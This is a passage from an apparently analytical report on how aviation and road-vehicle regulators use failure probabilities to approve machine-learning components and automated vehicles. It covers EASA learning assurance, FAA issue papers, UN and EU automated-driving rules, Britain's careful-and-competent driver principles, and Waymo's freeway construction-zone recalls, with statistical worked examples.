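Durand and colleagues wrote that their work was supporting the certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) of an autonomous cargo aircraft, a Cessna Caravan fitted with Xwing's Superpilot system. In 2023 Superpilot became the first large uncrewed system in its category to get an official FAA project, according to FLYING's *Joby Acquires Autonomous Flight Developer Xwing*. By the time Joby acquired Xwing, Superpilot had made more than 250 autonomous flights and 500 automatic landings.

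Joby Aviation, best known for its electric air taxi, bought Xwing's autonomy division in June 2024. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Joby's converted Caravan flew 3,199 miles across the United States in September 2026 without control inputs from the safety pilot on board. A pilot on the ground was in command, and the aircraft flew on an FAA experimental certificate for research and development. Joby had announced no date for commercial service, according to Clubic's *Un avion autonome réalise le tout premier vol transcontinental presque sans pilote*.

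An experimental certificate allows research flights without requiring the maker to meet the ordinary certification limits, so the crossing does not show that the FAA has accepted the runway detector argument. Joby reports more than 400 flights with the technology. Even if the detector had found the runway on every flight, with unchanged software, that would show only that its failure probability is below 0.75%.

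### EASA's learning assurance

EASA addresses the weaknesses of conventional software assurance with *learning assurance*. This is all the planned work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, keep that performance on new data, and tolerate small changes in its inputs.

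EASA and Daedalean developed a W-shaped process for doing this. The conventional process is a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The W adds a second V for learning:

1. Engineers turn the system's requirements into requirements for the data, then collect and label the data.
2. They choose the metrics and candidate networks, train, and evaluate the chosen network on test data that it has never seen.
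3. They convert the network for the aircraft's computer and check that its performance has survived.
4. Someone independent checks that the developers used the data properly, and that the data match the requirements.

The evaluation in step 2 should produce a *performance guarantee*, a limit on how much worse the network may do in operation than in tests. The failure cases and the guarantee then go into the safety assessment. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance asks for such limits in numbers. A simple one, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

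$$\text{true failure rate}\le\text{test failure rate}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of independent test cases and $M$ the number of candidate networks that the team tried on them. With 3,488 independent images, one candidate and 95% confidence, the added margin is 2.1 percentage points. With 20 candidates it is 2.9. To shrink the margin to $10^{-4}$ with one candidate, the team would need 150 million independent images. The failure-free test needs far fewer, but it applies only if the network makes no errors at all.

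All such guarantees assume that operational inputs come from the same distribution as the test data. Cima and colleagues therefore call it essential to monitor inputs for unfamiliar conditions. Their report does not bind EASA, although EASA staff helped write it.

The available methods are also less mature than the guidance implies. EASA commissioned a two-year study of them from Airbus Protect and two partners. In the resulting report, *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues found that no method for judging whether a data set is complete could be used on its own, and that all of them needed expert interpretation. Some measures meant to predict performance on new data correlated negatively with it. The targets in the report's practical examples were modest by aviation standards: a 10% word error rate for transcribing air traffic control, and 95% accuracy in finding damage on parked aircraft.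 These targets may be reasonable because the tools assist people who can catch mistakes, but the examples offer little experience with limits such as $10^{-4}$.

### Why EASA wants more than a probability

According to Durand and colleagues, EASA's 2023 guidance treats failure probabilities as "necessary but not sufficient". EASA's more recent documents are consistent with this. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, with a clear link to the safety assessment. A failure probability can supply part of that evidence, but EASA also wants robustness tests, controls on how developers select and label data, a workable role for the human operator, and a way to detect when conditions drift after approval. The failure probability for the runway detector covers none of these other requirements.

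EASA's guidance requires makers to trace how they produced each version of a network, from the raw data onwards. Durand and colleagues argue that a certifier needs to be able to trace only the finished network and the certification data. They consider records of the training data good practice but perhaps not critical for approval.

The disagreement matters less as direct evidence accumulates. Training records are a large part of the evidence after nine test flights, but they would tell a certifier little more about the failure probability after 30,000 clean and varied approaches. Conservative Bayesian inference could combine the records with the flight evidence. Suppose good learning assurance makes an assessor 90% confident that the detector misses the runway on at most 1 approach in 100,000. About 8,300 clean approaches, which the cargo airline would fly in 21 weeks, are then enough for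 95% confidence that the failure probability meets the limit of $10^{-4}$. As with cars, the 90% is the hard part to justify, because regulators have little experience with learned components.

At first, EASA will not accept learned components at assurance levels A or B, and at other levels it will accept only networks that finish learning before they enter service. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it also won't lower the assurance level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. The runway detector qualifies as level C, but its makers couldn't use the monitors around it to justify doing less of the work that level requires.

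EASA's terms differ from those used for cars. As *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* explains, EASA calls the operating conditions for the whole system the *operational domain* and reserves "operational design domain" for those of the learned component. In these terms, the proposed 2-mile restriction would narrow the detector's operational design domain but leave the aircraft's operational domain unchanged.

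### The rules and the industry standard

The guidance so far has no legal force of its own. EASA's first step towards rules is Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA plans a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

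Public comment on the first proposal closed in March 2026. By 10 September, EASA had still not published its responses, and the second proposal had not appeared, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

The first proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not an aircraft that lands with nobody on board. EASA calls that kind of system "advanced automation", and rules for it are still at the concept paper stage. EASA (2026) invited comments on the paper until 12 August. A runway detector that helps a pilot could therefore come under the proposed rules well before the same detector in an uncrewed Caravan.

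The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general rules. For each new kind of system, it agrees with the applicant on what evidence will count and records this in an *issue paper*. One of the first approved papers covers a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins and the FAA chose this network because it is level D and the pilot can ignore it. For the same reasons, the project gives little indication of how the FAA would treat a failure probability at level C. The FAA has since told industry that it expects evidence on six properties of a trained model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. These are measurements of the finished network, much closer to what Durand and colleagues propose than to a record of how developers built it.

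Both regulators have been waiting for a common standard from a joint committee of SAE's G-34 and EUROCAE's WG-114. The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, would serve the same purpose for learned components as the existing software standard does for ordinary code. Its first edition will leave out levels A and B because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's main concern is that the draft emphasises the development process over testing of the deployed network. EASA is mostly concerned about timing, because it wants to use the standard in its rulemaking.

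The standard's publication has slipped. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are scheduled for June 2027.

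## How road vehicle approval uses failure probabilities

Road vehicle authorities have no equivalent of aviation's table of maximum failure probabilities. In their recent rules, they compare an automated vehicle with human drivers and mostly let the manufacturer decide whether to quantify the comparison. A failure probability can support an application for approval, but an authority will rarely approve or reject a vehicle because of one.

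### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted worldwide rules for automated driving systems. The rules come in two versions with matching technical content. One is a UN Regulation for places such as the European Union, where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists 12 votes for the Global Technical Regulation, including those of China, the EU, Japan and the United States, and three abstentions.

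Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes what a manufacturer must do:

- run a safety management system (documented processes for controlling risk over the vehicle's whole life), which internal and external auditors check;
- test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulation is credible;
- write a safety case arguing that the system is free from unreasonable risk;
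- monitor the vehicles in service, and investigate and report safety-relevant events.

The performance requirements contain no numbers. One of them is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. This works as a failure indicator, but using it as an acceptance criterion would require a failure probability of zero, which no test can show.

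The limit comes instead from the safety case, in which the manufacturer must show that the residual risk is below a threshold of "unreasonable risk". The general benchmark is a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, according to the UN Regulation quoted in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026).

A quantitative claim can enter at this point. Suppose a robotaxi meets five sharp cut-ins per 1,000 miles, hits the other car in one of every 50,000, and injures someone in a tenth of those collisions. Cut-ins then add

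$$0.005\times0.00002\times0.1=10^{-8}$$

injury crashes per mile, or 0.01 per million miles. The first factor would come from driving logs, the second from simulation and the third from accident records. The manufacturer would repeat this for other situations, add up the results and compare the total with a human benchmark. The authority can then question each factor separately, and the rules on credible simulation apply directly to the second.

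A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). Sidley points out that the text has to work under different approval regimes and leaves each country some freedom in applying it, which is probably one reason for this approach. Car industry federations also praised the safety case approach for leaving room for innovation. A fixed set of tests would also have a weakness, because a manufacturer could tune its system to pass them.

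The drawback of this flexibility is that two authorities may accept different evidence for the same claim. Guidance on what evidence is sufficient was still in draft when the forum voted. Countries can also add stricter rules, and China's representative said that its national regulation would build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions.

### The EU's figure of one death per ten million hours

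The EU already had rules for some driverless vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers those that work in a predefined area, run between fixed hubs or park themselves. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain.

The manufacturer has to define its own acceptance criteria. A footnote gives the example of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, which "could be considered" for bringing such systems to market, given current accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. The manufacturer may use another metric or method if it can show that this results in an absence of unreasonable risk.

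The Commission's research centre stresses in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) that the figure is only an example. It covers deaths among all road users involved in an accident, not only the vehicle's passengers. Because the figure is an average over the whole transport system, the guidance suggests deriving a separate threshold for each use, for instance by comparing a driverless shuttle with buses or a robotaxi with taxis.

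A limit on deaths per hour is stricter per mile for faster vehicles. At $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, a shuttle travelling at 10 miles per hour would cause one death per 100 million miles, and a motorway truck travelling at 50 miles per hour would cause one per 500 million. Ciuffo and colleagues accept deaths per kilometre or per trip as alternatives.

No manufacturer could demonstrate this figure on the road before approval. The failure-free formula, which ISO 21448 also uses, requires 30 million hours without a death, which would take 100 vehicles 34 years of running day and night. An applicant who adopts the figure has to support it mainly with simulation, scenario tests and evidence from similar vehicles.

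An overall figure is also not enough. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle will not increase risk overall and, separately, that it will not increase risk in each safety-relevant scenario. In an invented example, 1% of driving is in heavy rain:

| | Human drivers, injury crashes per million miles | Automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Dry or light rain | 3 | 0.5 |
| Heavy rain | 6 | 12 |
| All driving | 3.03 | 0.62 |

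This vehicle has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall but still fails the scenario criterion, because it is twice as dangerous as they are in heavy rain. Showing that a vehicle meets this criterion takes far more evidence than showing that it is safer overall. Even a vehicle that never crashed would need to drive 500,000 miles in heavy rain to show, with 95% confidence, that it beats the human rate there. With heavy rain making up 1% of its driving, that means 50 million miles in total.

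For some scenarios the regulation sets fixed limits instead. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ the maximum braking, $\rho$ the time needed to start braking and $\tau$ the time needed to reach full braking. For a vehicle with seated, belted passengers, these are 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 50 km/h the limit is 1.41 seconds, or a gap of about 20 metres. If passengers are standing, the vehicle can brake at only 2.4 m/s², and the limit rises to 3.05 seconds.

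Such a rule is clear and easy to test, but meeting it shows little about how often the vehicle will fail. Ten successes in ten runs show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability under those test conditions is below 26%. The authority makes spot checks of this kind and examines the manufacturer's documents and safety management. If the authority is satisfied, then under the regulation, the residual risk is considered acceptable for entry into service, while the manufacturer stays responsible for the vehicle's safety.

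### Britain's careful and competent driver

Great Britain has chosen to describe good driving rather than set a limit on harm. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires principles that ministers will use to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The Department for Transport published ten draft principles in June 2026. Under the draft, self-driving vehicles should, for example, obey traffic laws and temporary restrictions such as roadworks, respond proactively to hazards, adapt to weather, and interact safely with emergency services.

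The draft sets the standard as a "careful and competent" human driver, which is higher than the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Members of the public in workshops for the department tended to describe such driving by what the driver does, not by statistics. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, in which the benchmark is a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

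The British system still allows numerical evidence. If a manufacturer compares its vehicle with human drivers, then under the tenth principle the data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. A manufacturer therefore couldn't simply use a crash comparison from Phoenix. The department must also report every year on whether authorised vehicles are meeting the Act's two aims, which are to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers and to make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

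### Numerical targets or behaviours

During the British consultation, one respondent and one workshop participant proposed a numerical standard, such as requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department rejected the idea for three reasons. British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. A fair benchmark is hard to choose, because risk varies between types of road and local police data are unreliable. Finally, collision figures will arrive too late to help with the first authorisations.

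The strength of the objection about data depends on the outcome being measured and on how safe the vehicles are. The table shows roughly how long a pilot of 50 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need to run to have a good chance (at least 80%, except in the last row) of showing that its cars are safer than human drivers. The comparison uses the American benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles.

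| Outcome | True safety of the cars | Miles needed | Time for the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 80% fewer than human drivers | 1.7 million | 11 months |
| Injury crashes | 20% fewer | 33 million | 18 years |
| Deaths | Any, if no deaths occur | 275 million | 150 years |

If the cars did as well as Waymo's appear to, a modest pilot could therefore test a target for injury crashes but not one for deaths. The benchmark is a harder problem, because nobody has measured the crash rate of careful and competent drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues add that the people involved in fatal accidents are not representative of such drivers, and suggest a more ambitious threshold to compensate.

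The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), commenting on the draft EU regulation, called for acceptance criteria stricter than current accident rates, since the EU aims to halve road deaths and serious injuries this decade. It wanted the criteria to cover serious injuries as well as deaths. A numerical target is also easier to check against later evidence than a qualitative one such as being "considerate around pedestrians". If a manufacturer promises at most one injury crash per million miles and its fleet has four per million miles, it has clearly missed the target.

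Industry mostly prefers to base the principles on behaviours instead of numerical targets. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the British technology trade body techUK supports this approach and calls the careful and competent standard demanding. It also asks for further guidance and for regulators to judge classes of behaviour proportionately and in context.

That request points to a gap in the behavioural approach. Every driver sometimes misreads a road sign, so a principle about obeying signs needs some tolerance, and that tolerance is a failure probability even if nobody states it. The department also assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will make the roads safer overall. That is plausible, but a vehicle could behave well in every test and still fail in untested conditions. The two approaches work better together, because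 the behavioural standard defines what counts as a failure and the probability sets how often it may happen in each condition.

### Waymo on California's freeways

The freeway ban that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed on Waymo, described earlier, turned on a behaviour in one condition, not on the overall crash rate. The Los Angeles Times had found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The trouble at freeway construction zones had built up over several months:

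| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo begins offering freeway rides to the public |
| May 2026 | Waymo pauses them after its cars enter closed construction zones |
| June 2026 | Waymo recalls nearly 3,900 cars over the problem |
| 29 July 2026 | Freeway rides resume, starting in Phoenix |
| 5 November 2026 | Three cars enter a closure on Route 101 |
| 6 November 2026 | Another car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic |
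| 11 November 2026 | The DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from freeways |
| 19 November 2026 | Waymo files a new recall for closed freeway lanes, without a finished remedy |

Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents before the first recall. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the DMV explained the ban by pointing to the workers and equipment in construction zones.

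Such incidents can have little effect on a crash rate. Suppose a car comes to a closed lane once per 10,000 miles, enters it one time in 100, and injures someone in one of every 100 entries. This would add 0.01 injury crashes per million miles, raising Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.68. Yet one in every 100 cars that reached a closed lane would drive into the area where people were working. The human benchmark in Waymo's published comparison also leaves out freeways, so the comparison is not direct evidence about freeway driving.

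The EU's scenario criterion would require a manufacturer to address roadworks separately if they count as a safety-relevant scenario, and Britain's draft principles mention them explicitly. The DMV's ban covers only freeway driving, so it targets the failure more precisely than a full suspension would, but it also rules out the great majority of freeway miles, which have no construction.

The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. CBS News reports that the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and that Waymo will continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. The announced conditions don't include a failure probability, but one would be useful. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 different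 closures without entering any. The closures must be different because several cars running the same software at the same closure provide little more evidence than one car.

### What monitoring after approval can correct

The EU regulation requires manufacturers to notify authorities without delay of critical occurrences, which are collisions that cause an injury needing medical help, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold. They have one month to report other listed occurrences that they need to remedy. Every year they must report on the whole fleet and show that its performance is consistent with what the authority assessed before approval. A failure probability in the safety case is therefore a forecast that can be tested against the yearly reports.

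Monitoring works best on failures that are fairly frequent and easy to recognise, even if they occur in conditions that nobody listed. Waymo's second recall of November 2026 followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer directing traffic, and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Few engineers would have listed that as a test scenario. Waymo had finished updating its cars by 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

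Finding a fault is easier than showing that a repair has worked. Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway lanes again by November. Federal investigators are also examining whether a software update in late 2025 failed to stop the cars from passing school buses, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. Waymo describes its recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. That description is reasonable for a first recall, but after a second for much the same failure, a regulator has good reason to ask for evidence that the repair works before the cars return. Miles driven on the old software are evidence about the new software only to the extent that the update did no harm.

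Monitoring is also slow to reveal rare failures. Suppose a manufacturer claims $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, and its fleet of 250 vehicles runs for a million hours in total in a year. If the true rate is ten times higher, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies that year. One death would not prove the claim wrong either, because there is about a 10% chance of at least one death even at the claimed rate. Injuries and near misses give earlier warning, but only if the rules require someone to record them. A car that enters an empty work zone and hits nothing does not meet the EU's definition of a critical occurrence, so it would not trigger the immediate notification.

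Reports also come too late to prevent the harm that revealed the problem. The number of people hurt before it is corrected depends on fleet size and how quickly the manufacturer or the authority acts.

### Unresolved risk on public roads

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that European approval never resolves the uncertainty about how autonomous vehicles will behave. Authorities cannot fully inspect or verify that behaviour in a laboratory, so the EU regulation limits where the vehicles may drive, has them tested as a whole in chosen scenarios, and relies on road testing and surveillance after they reach the market. Eriksson argues that this removes the distinction between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects of a continuing experiment.

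The arithmetic supports Eriksson on the uncertainty, because an authority that approves a vehicle against the EU's indicative figure cannot have seen anything close to 30 million hours of driving. The usual reply is that some evidence comes only from deployment, since simulators cover only the conditions that engineers put into them and deaths are too rare for a test programme to count. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's proposal for staged release, described earlier, is a method for gathering that evidence. The Department for Transport adds that delay postpones the safety benefits the department expects from good automated vehicles.

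Staged deployment limits the harm from common defects. Suppose a new system has an unknown defect that injures someone once per 100,000 miles, and that engineers need a week after the first injury to find the cause and withdraw the software. A pilot of 20 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cause 0.14 further injuries in that week, on average, while a fleet of 3,000 cars would cause 21.

But the stages have to be long enough to reveal such a defect. California requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one before a light vehicle can apply for deployment, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. The defect in this example would have a 61% chance of injuring nobody during the driverless stage.

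The reply is less convincing on Eriksson's other point, that the public have become experimental subjects. Pedestrians and road workers did not agree to take part, and the value of the evidence does not change that. Authorities could make the arrangement fairer by publishing the data and deciding in advance which results would stop an expansion. Even then, a defect that kills one person per 100 million miles would take an average of 137 years to cause a death in the 20-car pilot, but only 11 months in the 3,000-car fleet, so it would probably go unnoticed until the staged approvals were complete.
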